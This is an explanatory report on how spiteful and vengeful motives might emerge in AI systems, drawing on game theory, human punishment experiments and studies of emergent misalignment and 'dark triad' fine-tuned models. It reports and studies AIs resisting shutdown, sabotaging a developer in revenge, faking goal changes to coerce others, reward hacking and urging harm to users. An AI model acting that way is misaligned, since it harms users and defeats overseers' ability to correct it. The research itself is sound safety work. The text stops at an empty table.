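Macé and colleagues therefore suggest that training AIs on many games like Chicken could create pressure towards a general preference for harming others. By the same reasoning, training on joint projects, where one agent's effort makes another's more productive, could create pressure towards altruism. An AI trained on a mixture of the two might learn to tell the situations apart, or it might learn a single disposition that does tolerably well on average, and we can't predict which from the theory alone.

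### When rivals can't see the spite

If a selfish rival can't tell that it faces a spiteful agent, it has no reason to retreat, and the spiteful agent earns less than a selfish one would. Possajennikov found that only selfish preferences are stable when agents lack this information. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion for two-player games in general. When agents can't observe each other's preferences, any stable outcome is one that agents maximising their material payoffs could have reached.

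But occasional recognition may be enough. Suppose a few spiteful agents enter a selfish population, and rivals who don't recognise them assume everyone is selfish. An agent with α = 1 does better than the selfish agents only if its rivals recognise it more than two-thirds of the time. An agent with α = 0.1 needs recognition only about 8% of the time, because it loses little when nobody recognises it. Heifetz and colleagues proved something similar for overconfidence, which can also make rivals back off. The stable amount falls as preferences become harder to see, but it reaches zero only if nobody ever sees them or the agents don't affect each other.

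Agents may not need to see each other's preferences directly. Heifetz and colleagues point out that players who know very little about each other can reach the same outcome by repeatedly adjusting to each other's actions, provided that they learn faster than selection changes the population. This could describe two AI systems that train against each other for thousands of rounds, but not an AI that meets a stranger once and has no record of the stranger's past behavior.

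Too much transparency can also undermine spite. Dekel and colleagues found that when agents can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. The outcome at α = 1/3 is not efficient, because both agents could earn 1/8 by producing 1/4 each. It is stable in the producer example because agents there vary only in a single fixed weight. Newcomers with more complicated preferences could produce 3/8 against the existing agents but 1/4 with each other. They would do as well as the existing agents in mixed pairs and better among themselves, so they would spread.

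*Evolution of Preferences* does not consider deception, but *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019) does, and it also finds that essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable. Under mild assumptions, an efficient outcome survives only if an agent loses more by deceiving others than it could gain by deviating from that outcome. Spite therefore seems most likely to spread as a commitment device among agents that can recognise an aggressive opponent but can't recognise and reward a conditionally cooperative one.

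### Scoring agents against each other

Selection on relative scores can also favour harm that the victim never notices. Suppose developers run two agents in the producer game and keep whichever earns more. A spiteful agent with α = 1 that meets an unsuspecting selfish rival earns 1/12, while the rival earns 1/18. The developers therefore keep the spiteful agent, even though it gave up a quarter of what it could have earned.

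Both agents sell at the same price, so the agent that produces more will win as long as the price is above zero. Under this rule, the more spiteful agent keeps winning until both have α = 1. Each then produces 1/2, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. Selection on absolute profit would have stopped at α = 1/3 with full information, and at α = 0 with none. Macé and colleagues call this kind of spite a direct proxy for reward, because lowering the other agent's score is itself a way to succeed.

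Caspar Oesterheld describes the same incentive for human contestants in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Researchers often look for good strategies in games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by running a tournament and honouring the top entries. Oesterheld imagines that players occasionally get a chance to lower an opponent's score by 100 points, undetected and without affecting their own score. Contestants paid by rank would always have a reason to do this, and would even give up a few points for the chance, while those paid by the point would have none.

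The incentive for spite is strongest with two contestants, whose interests are completely opposed. In a larger field, a randomly chosen opponent is less likely to be the rival an agent needs to beat. As a rough illustration, if each of *n* agents is scored by its own payoff minus the average of everyone else's, its spite weight towards any one of them is 1/(n − 1), which is 1 for two agents and about 0.01 for a hundred. But Oesterheld notes that if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, they are effectively in a two-player contest, however many others take part. He also guesses that the problem is fairly small in the simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments that people have mostly run, since these offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself.

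His proposed solution shows that ranking entrants doesn't have to reward spite. The organisers split the entrants into two groups, have each entrant play only against the other group, and rank it only within its own. An entrant never plays the competitors it is ranked against, so it gains nothing by hurting the opponents it does play. The drawback is that the tournament gives less information about each strategy, since with 40 entrants, each would face 20 opponents instead of 39.

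Much of the relative scoring in language model training doesn't reward sabotage. Common reinforcement learning methods, which train a model by rewarding some of its outputs, sample several answers to a question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. One answer can't make another worse. That would change if developers compared agents that shared an environment, such as coding agents that could delete each other's files on the same cluster.

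Competition between teams could produce spite aimed specifically at rival teams. Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict*, modelled a conflict between two groups and found that selection can favour altruism within a group combined with spite towards the rival group. Macé and colleagues suggest that something similar might happen in training when groups of agents compete for scarce resources or when developers select whole groups by relative performance. Agents trained this way could cooperate very well with their own side, so a developer who tested only teamwork would miss any spite towards rivals.

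### Punishments that training never tests

Vengefulness could also survive because training gives no feedback on it. Macé and colleagues give the toy example of a grim trigger, a strategy for repeated games in which an agent cooperates until its partner defects once and then punishes the partner forever. Two agents that play this way and never make a mistake will always cooperate. They never carry out the punishment, so its severity never lowers their reward.

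Suppose two agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each earns 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. An agent that defects while its partner cooperates earns 5, a gain of 2. After each round there is a 90% chance of another. One round of mutual defection as punishment would reduce the defector's earnings by 1.8 on average, which is not quite enough to deter it. With two rounds, it would lose 3.42, which is enough. But agents that threaten two rounds of punishment and agents that threaten endless punishment earn the same in training, because neither kind has to punish.

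An agent that would punish to deter and one that would punish because it wants defectors to suffer behave identically as long as nobody defects. Macé and colleagues suggest that the second motive may even be easier to learn, since an agent that wants to hurt defectors doesn't have to work out what each punishment would achieve. The difference would appear only after training, when another agent defected or seemed to.

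In the toy example, training only fails to select against harsh punishment, so the harshness has to come from somewhere else. It might be left over from an earlier stage of training when defection was common, or the agent might have picked it up from human examples. Unlike in the toy example, real reinforcement learning usually makes agents try random actions, so some of them will defect by accident. If both sides then lose hundreds of rounds to punishment, training will favour more forgiving agents. The problem seems more serious for very severe punishments of offences so rare that they might never occur in training.

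### From winning to wanting others to lose

In indirect evolution models, agents inherit a spite weight and carry it from one encounter to the next. Developers normally reward an AI's behaviour rather than give it a spite weight, and whatever goals it acquires are a by-product. So if training rewards spiteful behaviour, the agent might learn to want its rival's loss, or it might learn only to want a high score and harm the rival when that helps.

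This ambiguity is clear in self-play, where a system trains against copies of itself. In a zero-sum game such as chess or Go, one side's gain is the other's loss, so m_j = −m_i. The formula for a spiteful agent, m_i − α·m_j, then becomes (1 + α)·m_i. A selfish agent and a spiteful one therefore prefer the same moves and get the same reward in training. Macé and colleagues worry that many zero-sum games in training could create pressure towards generalised spite. The algebra supports the weaker claim that these games favour neither motive over the other. Which one an agent learns would depend on which is easier to learn and on what else it trains on.

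Population-based training resembles the economists' models more closely. Developers train many agents at once and replace the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. If the agents play against each other and developers judge them by rank, the relative-score argument applies directly. If developers judge each agent by its own score, training favors spite only if it raises that score by changing how opponents behave, so opponents need some way to learn whom they are facing.

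Reinforcement learning with several language models in one environment, such as a simulated market or negotiation, falls somewhere in between. The models can read each other's messages, which may reveal much about how they will behave. But ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other agents as part of the environment, so it will reinforce a reputation for spite only if opponents react to that reputation during the play that counts towards the reward. An agent gets no credit for concessions that its opponents make out of fear in the next training run.

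Spite that is rewarded in a training game would matter much more if it persisted outside the game. To test whether it does, researchers would need to train two groups of similar agents, one in a game that rewards hurting rivals and one in a game that doesn't. They would then give both groups a chance to lower a stranger's score by giving up a little of their own, in an unfamiliar task with no ranking and no future rounds. If the first group did this more often, that would suggest it had learned more than how to win one kind of game.

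### Selection for selfishness

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes a broader argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition can be expected to produce selfish AI systems. Natural selection, he argues, applies wherever things vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions. Companies will copy the systems that perform best, and a system willing to break the law when it won't get caught has options that a scrupulous one lacks. Over many generations, the most influential systems would be those that spread at the expense of others, including people.

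This process doesn't require malice. Hendrycks gives the example of male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother will then mate again sooner. The lion gains nothing from the cubs' suffering as such. Hendrycks also doubts that an AI obsessed with making paperclips would do well among rivals without that obsession, because it would spend resources on something that didn't help it compete. The same objection applies to an AI that spends resources on making others lose.

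The objection is strongest in a crowded market. If one of a hundred firms pays to ruin a competitor, the other 98 share the benefit without sharing the cost. The objection is weaker when a few leading developers compete for the same customers, since a firm is then more likely to gain from a rival's loss. The two accounts also overlap, because Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever its motives. Spite that made rivals retreat would therefore count as selfish too. Still, his argument gives a reason to expect that selection in the wider economy would produce mostly indifferent systems, with spite limited to cases where it gives an advantage.

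### Changing one's own goals to bargain better

An AI that understood the strategic value of spite might adopt it even if training didn't select for it. Agents tend to protect their goals from change, but in 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro pointed out that an AI might add a term to its utility function that encourages revenge even when revenge harms the AI. It might then show this term to its opponents to deter them from attacking.

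Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. An AI would usually change its goals in this way only if it expected the change to serve its old goals, it cared how other agents would treat it, and those agents could at least partly observe its goals. An AI that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else would not care how others treated it, so it would have no reason to change.

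In one of their examples, two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that would find anything less than $80 unbearable, and can prove it, will probably get $80, because the other would rather have $20 than nothing. If both agents are like this, they get nothing, like the two producers with α = 1. In another example, an AI wants Alice to treat it well and threatens to punish her if she doesn't. She ignores the threat because, once she had misbehaved, punishing her would do the AI more harm than good. If the AI visibly changed itself so that it would hate to leave a threat unfulfilled, she would have to take the threat seriously.

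Miller and colleagues argue that a reputation for carrying out threats means less for an agent that can rewrite itself. Such an agent could break its word and then win back trust by making another visible change to itself, so it has less to lose from a bad reputation, and others know this.

By the same reasoning, an AI could also make itself care about its allies or hate breaking promises. In the story that opens the paper, an AI that wants paperclips gives equal weight to its programmers' desires so that they won't switch it off. An AI that can verifiably change its goals could presumably also bind itself to one specific threat, which would deter an opponent without giving the AI a general wish to hurt anyone. Because the AI would gain most by only pretending to change, opponents would demand evidence that is hard to fake.

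But a real change would be hard to undo. Once an AI wanted revenge for its own sake, it would judge any further change by whether it helped it get revenge. Miller and colleagues expect such an AI to guard against its earlier self too, for example by searching its own code for a hidden mechanism that would restore its old goals. So an AI that adopted a desire for revenge to impress its rivals could keep that desire after those rivals were gone.

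## How common revenge and spite are in human behaviour

An AI system might also learn to be vengeful or spiteful from people, even without any competition in training. Developers train language models on what people have written and then on people's judgements of the models' answers, so it matters how often people want to hurt each other, and why. Economists have studied this by giving people real money and letting them take it from one another.

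### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students in groups of four. In each round, every student got 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so contributing one token earned the group 1.6 tokens in total but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. If everyone contributed everything, each would earn 32 tokens instead of 20. But any one of them could earn more by keeping their tokens and still receiving a share from the others' contributions.

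In half of the rounds, students could see what the other members of their group had contributed and pay to punish them. The first punishment point cost one token and took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round, and large punishments cost more per point. Some groups stayed together for ten rounds. The experimenters reshuffled the other groups after every round, so a punisher was very unlikely to benefit if the target behaved better later. Selfish people would never punish in reshuffled groups, and if everyone were selfish, the option to punish would make no difference.

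Students contributed much more when punishment was possible. Average contributions in the reshuffled groups were 11.5 tokens with punishment and 3.7 without. In the fixed groups, they were 17.0 and 7.5. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of students in the fixed groups contributed everything they had, while 53% of the same students contributed nothing in the last round without it. People in the fixed groups who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points, enough to cut their earnings for the round by about two-thirds.

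Punishment worked well here because people aimed it mostly at those who contributed little. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that this doesn't happen everywhere. They ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, where students could pay one token to take three from someone else. Students in every city punished people who contributed less than they did. In some cities, they were just as harsh towards people who contributed the same or more. Cities with more of this antisocial punishment had lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). Students in Boston contributed 18 of their 20 tokens on average, while those in Athens contributed 5.7, slightly less than the 6.4 they contributed when nobody could punish.

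Herrmann and colleagues think revenge probably explains antisocial punishment in most of the cities. Students who had lost more to punishment in one round spent more on punishing cooperators in the next, and this effect was highly significant in seven of the 16 cities. The students never learned who had punished them, so they may have hit back at the high contributors because those were the most likely to have done it. Some may instead have wanted to end up with more than the others, or resented people who made them look bad. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak or where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. A model could therefore learn different things about punishment depending on whose behaviour it learns from.

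Retaliation can also go back and forth. *I Dare You to Punish Me* reports another cooperation experiment, and counts a vendetta when one player punishes another, the other retaliates and the first punishes again. When a contributor punished a non-contributor, a vendetta followed in 23% of cases, compared with about half for other opening punishments. People seem to accept punishment more readily when they can see that they deserved it. Of the 71 vendettas in the main game, 46% stopped only because the players ran out of rounds.

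### Whether people punish to deter

We can't tell from these games whether people punish to deter or because they want wrongdoers to suffer. Even in the reshuffled groups, a punisher might have hoped that the target would treat the next group better.

Psychologists have tried to separate the desire for deterrence from the desire for retribution by changing the details of imaginary crimes. Someone who wants to deter should choose a sentence based on factors such as how likely further crimes are, while someone who wants retribution should care mostly about how bad the crime was. In studies by Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) and Carlsmith (2006), the severity of the crime affected people's choices more than factors relevant to deterrence did, according to the summary in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014). *Analysis of personal psychological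 motivation and social psychological motivation of Retaliatory Justice* reports a similar pattern among Chinese university students, but its evidence about deterrence is weak because the students didn't respond as intended to the details about how hard the crime was to detect.

In all of these studies, respondents gave up nothing by choosing a harsh sentence. Crockett and colleagues tested whether people would pay for retribution that could not deter anyone. They had 111 young men each play 54 games, always with different partners. In each game, the man and a bystander could each entrust five Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the trustee then returned none of it, a quarter or half. The man received another five francs and could spend any of it to punish the trustee, who lost two francs for each one spent.

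Trustees found out about the punishment in the open version but not in the hidden one, where they couldn't work it out from their final payment because they didn't know how much money had originally come in. The men had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this. Even in the hidden version, they punished trustees more often and more heavily for returning nothing than for returning a fair share. The effect of unfairness on the likelihood of punishment (Cohen's d) was 0.61 in the hidden version and 1.08 in the open one, where 0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large.

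Some of the men might have wanted to bring down anyone who had more money, so Crockett and colleagues included games in which a computer decided how much the trustee returned. The men spent less on hidden punishment in those games than when the trustee had chosen to return nothing, so they partly wanted to hurt someone who had done wrong. On the simple payoff formula, secretly giving up one franc to take two from someone makes sense only if the spite weight α towards that person is above 0.5. A few francs' worth of unfairness from a stranger was apparently enough to produce a weight that high in some of these men, at least briefly.

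People also seem to care about deterrence. The men punished more when the trustee would find out, though Crockett and colleagues acknowledge that the men may have wanted the trustee to feel bad. *Punishment*, a review of what punishment is for, cites work by Krasnow and colleagues in which people were more willing to pay to punish someone for cheating a third person if they expected the cheater to harm them too, which makes sense if they were trying to protect themselves.

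In 2019, Jackson, Choi and Gelfand reviewed research on revenge. According to Macé and colleagues, the review suggests that people don't consciously consider deterrence when deciding how to take revenge, and that they sometimes take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Macé and colleagues say this could be because vengefulness evolved to deter and then spread to cases where it doesn't, or because it evolved for some other reason.

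A desire for revenge can deter others even if the person who feels it never thinks about deterrence. Fehr and Gächter mention Hirshleifer and Frank's hypothesis that emotions make threats credible, which is the commitment argument from the previous section applied to people. But an AI that learned to punish by copying people would also copy punishment that achieves nothing.

### Destroying money without a grievance

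In 2001, Zizzo and Oswald ran an experiment in which people could burn each other's money without gaining anything, and people did. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2008), Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the burning to a dislike of unfairness, because the participants used it to even out their payoffs.

Abbink and Sadrieh designed a game to remove this motive. They paid 40 students at Tilburg University to evaluate magazine advertisements, a tedious job that kept the students from guessing the experiment's purpose. Each student had an anonymous partner with the same expected earnings. After each round of work, each could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's money, at no cost or benefit to themselves. In the open version, each could see what the other had done. In the hidden version, chance also destroyed some of the money, so victims usually couldn't tell how much of the loss their partner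 had caused.

Students destroyed their partners' money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. Those who could expect to be poorer than their partners didn't destroy noticeably more. Nor did students who had just suffered large losses in the hidden version, but victims in the open version retaliated immediately. In both versions, destruction jumped in the last round, when partners could no longer retaliate. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that students in the open version held back out of fear rather than kindness.

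With only 20 pairs of students, the exact percentages don't mean much. Some students may also have destroyed money to retaliate in advance against partners they expected to do the same. But *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found similar behaviour. On average, people destroyed others' earnings in about 30% of cases where they had nothing to gain financially, and destroyed about 20% of the amount they could have. The rate ranged from 14% in cooperation games with rounds of counter-punishment to 60% in games designed to study vendettas. These averages mix spite with envy, retaliation and a dislike of inequality. Karakostas and colleagues found no sign that journals favoured studies with more destruction.

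People destroyed less when others could observe them and, in the money-burning games, when they had to pay to do it. Having an excuse makes people destroy more. In *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), people could pay to reduce a partner's earnings, and did so significantly more often when the partner might have lost the money by chance anyway.

### Which kinds of spite are common

Macé and colleagues think that a desire to punish at least some wrongdoing is ubiquitous in people, while a general desire to seriously harm others, whatever they have done, is rare. The Tilburg results are compatible with this view. Students there destroyed money in 30% or 40% of decisions, but they destroyed only small sums and gave up nothing to do it, so any α above zero would have been enough. Their behaviour suggests that weak spite is fairly common when nobody can trace it. As explained in the bargaining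 section, weak spite matters little between equals but could matter a great deal in a system that nobody can restrain.

Hostility to outsiders falls between revenge and spite in how common it is. According to Macé and colleagues, the desire to do great harm to members of other groups is more widespread than general spite and seems to have played a large part in genocides and war crimes. Karakostas and colleagues found a milder form in the laboratory, where people destroyed more of an outsider's money than of a fellow group member's. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in collectivist societies, and suggest that people there may be quicker to see strangers as outsiders.

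Surveys give another rough measure. *What is malevolence?*, an online review of research on harmful personality traits, reports answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. About 21% agreed that they would take a punch if someone they disliked would get two. Taken literally, this implies an α above 0.5 towards that person, the same threshold as for the men who punished in secret. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Some respondents were probably joking or exaggerating, though others may have hidden such feelings. Both questions are about particular people, so agreeing doesn't imply a wish to hurt just anyone.

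Researchers disagree about how much people punish wrongs done to others. Crockett and colleagues found that the men also punished, even in secret, trustees who had cheated the bystander, but less than those who had cheated them personally. Macé and colleagues note a dispute over whether such results hold outside the laboratory, citing Baumard (2010) and Marlowe and colleagues (2011). They may not, because an experimenter gives participants a safe and anonymous way to punish, whereas a bystander who confronts a thief in the street may get hurt. If fear of retaliation can cut the destruction of money from 39.4% to 8.5%, it could also stop most bystanders from stepping in.

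This dispute matters less for an AI system than for a theory of how human cooperation evolved. A system that moderates a forum or advises on sentencing is a third party with little to fear from the people it punishes, so its situation is more like a laboratory experiment than a confrontation on the street. People also sometimes enforce bad norms. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* gives the example of cultures in which people punish violations of sexual purity.

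### Why harmful traits go together

People who have one of these motives also tend to have the others. Psychologists use the term "dark traits" for sadism, psychopathy (callousness and impulsive antisocial behaviour), Machiavellianism (a readiness to exploit others for one's own ends), narcissism and several related traits, including spitefulness and vengefulness. *What is malevolence?* reports that almost all of them correlate substantially with one another. In 2018, Moshagen and colleagues proposed explaining these correlations with a general factor, which they called D, much as psychologists use a general factor of intelligence to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

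In the simplest model of this kind, each trait depends partly on D and partly on things specific to that trait. The correlation between two traits is then the product of their correlations with D. If spitefulness and sadism each correlated 0.7 with D, for example, they would correlate 0.49 with each other. People two standard deviations above average in spitefulness would, on average, be about one standard deviation above average in sadism. That is a strong tendency, but many spiteful people would still not be sadists.

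Moshagen and colleagues describe D, the dark factor of personality, as a tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly, disregarding harm to others or even seeking it, along with beliefs that justify doing so. This definition covers both indifference and spite, which are different motives, though a person who has one is more likely to have the other. Part of this correlation may come from overlap in how psychologists define and measure the traits. *What is malevolence?* also warns that D doesn't fully capture any single dark trait, and that people can easily hide their traits in a questionnaire.

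These correlations matter for AI if language models learn related traits together, as CLR's work on personas suggests. Training that made a model more callous could then make it more spiteful. But the model would learn how traits go together in text, which may differ from how they go together in people. For example, fictional villains probably combine more dark traits than most real people do.

Vengefulness may come with more than one set of other traits. *What is malevolence?* points out that people can accept retributivism on purely intellectual or ideological grounds, and that dark traits are compatible with sincere moral convictions. Examples of cruel people might therefore teach a model to want wrongdoers to suffer, but so might examples of stern and principled people. A model that learned it from the principled people could be honest and considerate in most situations, and a developer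 who looked only for villainous traits would miss its vengefulness.

### What people do and what they write

A language model learns mostly from what people write, and people don't always describe their motives accurately. After the games, Crockett and colleagues asked the men why they had punished. On a five-point scale, the men rated deterrence 3.06 on average and retribution only 1.75. Those who said they cared more about deterrence did spend more when the trustee would find out (a correlation of 0.42). But how much the men said they cared about retribution was almost uncorrelated (0.02) with how much they spent on it in secret. Similarly, only about 12% of respondents in the 2021 Socio-Economic Panel, a German survey, agreed that they take revenge when they suffer a serious wrong. A model trained on such statements could learn to explain retributive punishments in the language of deterrence.

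Text probably also underrepresents some kinds of spite and overrepresents others. Few people write about destroying a stranger's money for no reason, especially if they got away with it. Revenge for a serious wrong makes a much better story. Dumas's very long novel *The Count of Monte Cristo* is mostly about one man's revenge, although he comes to doubt it by the end. Online arguments are full of people demanding punishment for strangers, perhaps partly because they lose so little by it. Even single words can express a wish to punish. Fehr and Gächter give the example of "scabs", a name for workers who break a strike. During the British miners' strike of 1984, communities boycotted the shops and cinemas of people who supported the "scab union" and expelled them from football teams, bands and choirs.

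People have also written a great deal against revenge. The US National Council on Crime and Delinquency, for example, has declared that courts should not base sentences on revenge or retribution. But a writer can condemn revenge and still believe that wrongdoers should suffer. In his letter to the Romans, Paul tells Christians not to avenge themselves because God will repay the wrong, and various belief systems have held that sinners are condemned to eternal torment. A model could learn from such texts both that private revenge is wrong and that some people deserve extreme suffering.

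## How training on human text could pass on malicious traits

A language model can learn how vengeful people behave without behaving that way itself. Developers first train it to predict the next words in a huge collection of text (pretraining), then adjust it to answer as a helpful assistant (post-training). The malice in the text becomes a problem if the assistant acquires some of it.

### From text to characters

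To predict what people in a text will do next, a model often needs to represent what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. A model that can write this story has to represent that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know it. To predict the text of *The Count of Monte Cristo*, a model has to represent what a betrayed man would do to the people who betrayed him.

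Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, which they call the Assistant. People who use a chatbot are mostly dealing with this character, so to predict what the chatbot will do in a new situation, one should ask what the character would do.

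Some odd behaviour fits this account. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human author would. The Assistant also seems to borrow from fictional machines. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with an unfinished thought about hiding its secret goal, and the model completed it by giving the goal as making paperclips. That goal is a standard example in writing about AI takeover, and Claude's post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded it.

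Stories about malicious machines could therefore influence how real AIs behave. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of AI behaviour to the pretraining text. The finished assistant behaved worse when the added descriptions showed AIs behaving badly and better when they showed AIs behaving well.

### What later training selects

Post-training relies partly on people's ratings of the model's answers, and raters may prefer vengeful ones. Suppose a user writes that a colleague stole the credit for a project and asks for help getting even. The model could draft an email that humiliates the colleague in front of the whole office, or it could suggest taking the evidence to a manager. If raters prefer the email, perhaps because they are angry on the user's behalf, training will reinforce it. According to the persona selection model, this would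 also make the Assistant more like someone who writes such emails, and such a person might retaliate when wronged themselves.

This conjecture about raters is somewhat plausible, because researchers already suspect that training on human feedback makes models agree with users too readily, and taking a user's side in a quarrel is a kind of agreement. But Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report some evidence against it in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They measured how active various emotion concepts were inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 just before it answered emotionally charged messages, such as flattery or a question about how it feels about being withdrawn from service. Post-training made "spiteful", "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active, and "brooding" and "gloomy" more active. This suggests that post-training made the model itself less hostile, but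 it is weak evidence about whether the model would help a user take revenge.

A model might also learn to take revenge without anyone rewarding it for doing so. People usually think they deserve moral consideration. Marks and colleagues point out that a model which builds the Assistant out of human characters may represent the Assistant as thinking the same, whether or not the Assistant is conscious. If the Assistant also believes that people have mistreated it, for example by making it do menial work it never agreed to, the model may represent it as resenting its developer or humanity as a whole. The Assistant might then sabotage the developer in revenge.

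If the Assistant sabotaged Anthropic because it believed Anthropic had mistreated it, that would be vengefulness, even if the belief were false. Training the Assistant to deny that it has moral status could backfire, because the model might infer that the Assistant believes it does have moral status and that someone has forced it to lie. Marks and colleagues haven't seen Claude Opus 4.6 express resentment towards Anthropic, though it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product. Their theory predicts vengeful sabotage, but they don't report observing it.

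### When one bad trait brings others

If models learn whole characters, training that instils one trait should also bring out other traits that go with it in text. Three studies in the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of publications fit this prediction. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow dataset) to write insecure code. The models then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code in as many as 50% of cases, an effect called emergent misalignment. The answers included malicious advice and statements that AI should enslave humans.

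Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of person would slip security flaws into someone's code. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a model starts out 98% confident that the Assistant is helpful and competent, and gives a 1% chance that it is careless and a 1% chance that it is malicious. Suppose also that the chance of writing a given piece of insecure code without mentioning the flaw is 0.1% for a helpful Assistant, 20% for a careless one and 50% for a malicious one. If the model updated on one such example by Bayes' rule, it would become about 63% confident that the Assistant is malicious and only about 12% confident that it is helpful.

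If the user had instead asked for insecure code for a computer security class, all three characters would probably have complied, so the example would hardly change the probability the model assigns to each. In an earlier paper, Betley and colleagues found that changing the training data in this way prevented emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues caution that fine-tuning probably does more than update these probabilities, because post-training also creates some new internal representations.

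The calculation doesn't determine what kind of malicious character the model would adopt. A spiteful programmer would write the insecure code, but so would a spy or a science-fiction film villain. Because the code fits all of them, which one the model adopts presumably depends on which are common in the pretraining text.

The models' answers resemble a stock villain's. Wanting AI to enslave humans sounds like a wish for power, but it is also what evil computers want in films. Malicious advice is closer to spite, since the model gains nothing when a user follows it. But the model also gives up nothing by offering bad advice, so the advice is weak evidence of a preference for harm. The models also sometimes gave good answers, which would be surprising if they had a settled wish to hurt people.

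Marks and colleagues describe further evidence for the villain explanation. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that strongly controlled emergent misalignment. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed how often the model misbehaved. The pattern was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used milder training data in *School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset of over a thousand examples of reward hacking on harmless tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 fantasised about becoming a dictator, tried to evade shutdown and encouraged users to poison their husbands.

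Unlike dictatorship and survival, poisoning a husband is not about power, and it would harm someone the model has no reason to dislike. A spiteful system might recommend it, but so could a model imitating a murder mystery. None of this behaviour looks vengeful, because nobody had harmed the model.

Another study on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list trained GPT-4.1 on harmless data expressing unpopular tastes in music, architecture and the like. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average to the questions from the original emergent misalignment study. Further tests suggested that the unpopularity of the tastes caused the effect. Perhaps the model learned that the Assistant is someone who likes what other people dislike, and applied this to morals as well as taste. The 15.9% includes misaligned answers of every kind, so we can't tell from it how many were spiteful.

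In all three studies, training changed the models' behaviour well beyond what the training data showed. But the researchers weren't looking for spite in particular, and a model that has taken on the role of a villain may say spiteful things simply because villains do.

### Creating dark traits on purpose

Two studies in 2026 deliberately created malicious models using psychology's dark traits. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues made training data from personality questionnaires. For Machiavellianism, they trained the model to strongly agree or strongly disagree with each of 36 statements, whichever was more Machiavellian. They did the same for narcissism and psychopathy, made a fourth dataset combining all three traits, and created an opposite version of each dataset. They then fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on each of the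 eight datasets, producing 56 fine-tuned models.

The models then answered new questionnaires and moral dilemmas and played a lying game. Models trained on the 36 Machiavellian answers scored 4.22 out of 5 for Machiavellianism, compared with 2.73 for untrained models. Their psychopathy scores also rose, from 2.16 to 3.86. They endorsed 54% of harmful actions that neither moral rules nor good consequences could justify, up from 22%. On a scale where low scores mean taking pleasure in other people's pain, their score fell from 4.64 to 2.39. Of these results, this is the closest to sadism as this report defines it.

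The type of training accounted for 65% of the variation in overall dark-trait scores (a partial eta-squared of 0.65), 45% of the variation in pleasure at others' pain, and 32% of the variation in selfish lying. The comparison included models trained in the opposite direction, so these percentages don't measure the effect of dark training alone.

Lulla and colleagues conclude that small interventions can easily activate dark personas. The models had certainly learned more than particular answers, since none of the training items appeared in the new questionnaire. They hadn't just learned to agree with everything either, because half of the training answers were "strongly disagree". But most of the tests still relied on the model's answers about itself or an imaginary case. The fine-tuned models had also become worse at following ordinary instructions. In the lying game, a successful lie gained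 the liar money at the other player's expense, so a purely selfish model would lie too.

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) changed Llama 3.3's internal activity instead of retraining it. They had the model answer questionnaire items once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one, and looked for the features that differed most between the two. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They chose three features, labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences", and artificially strengthened them while the model answered new questions, a technique called steering.

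| Measure, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
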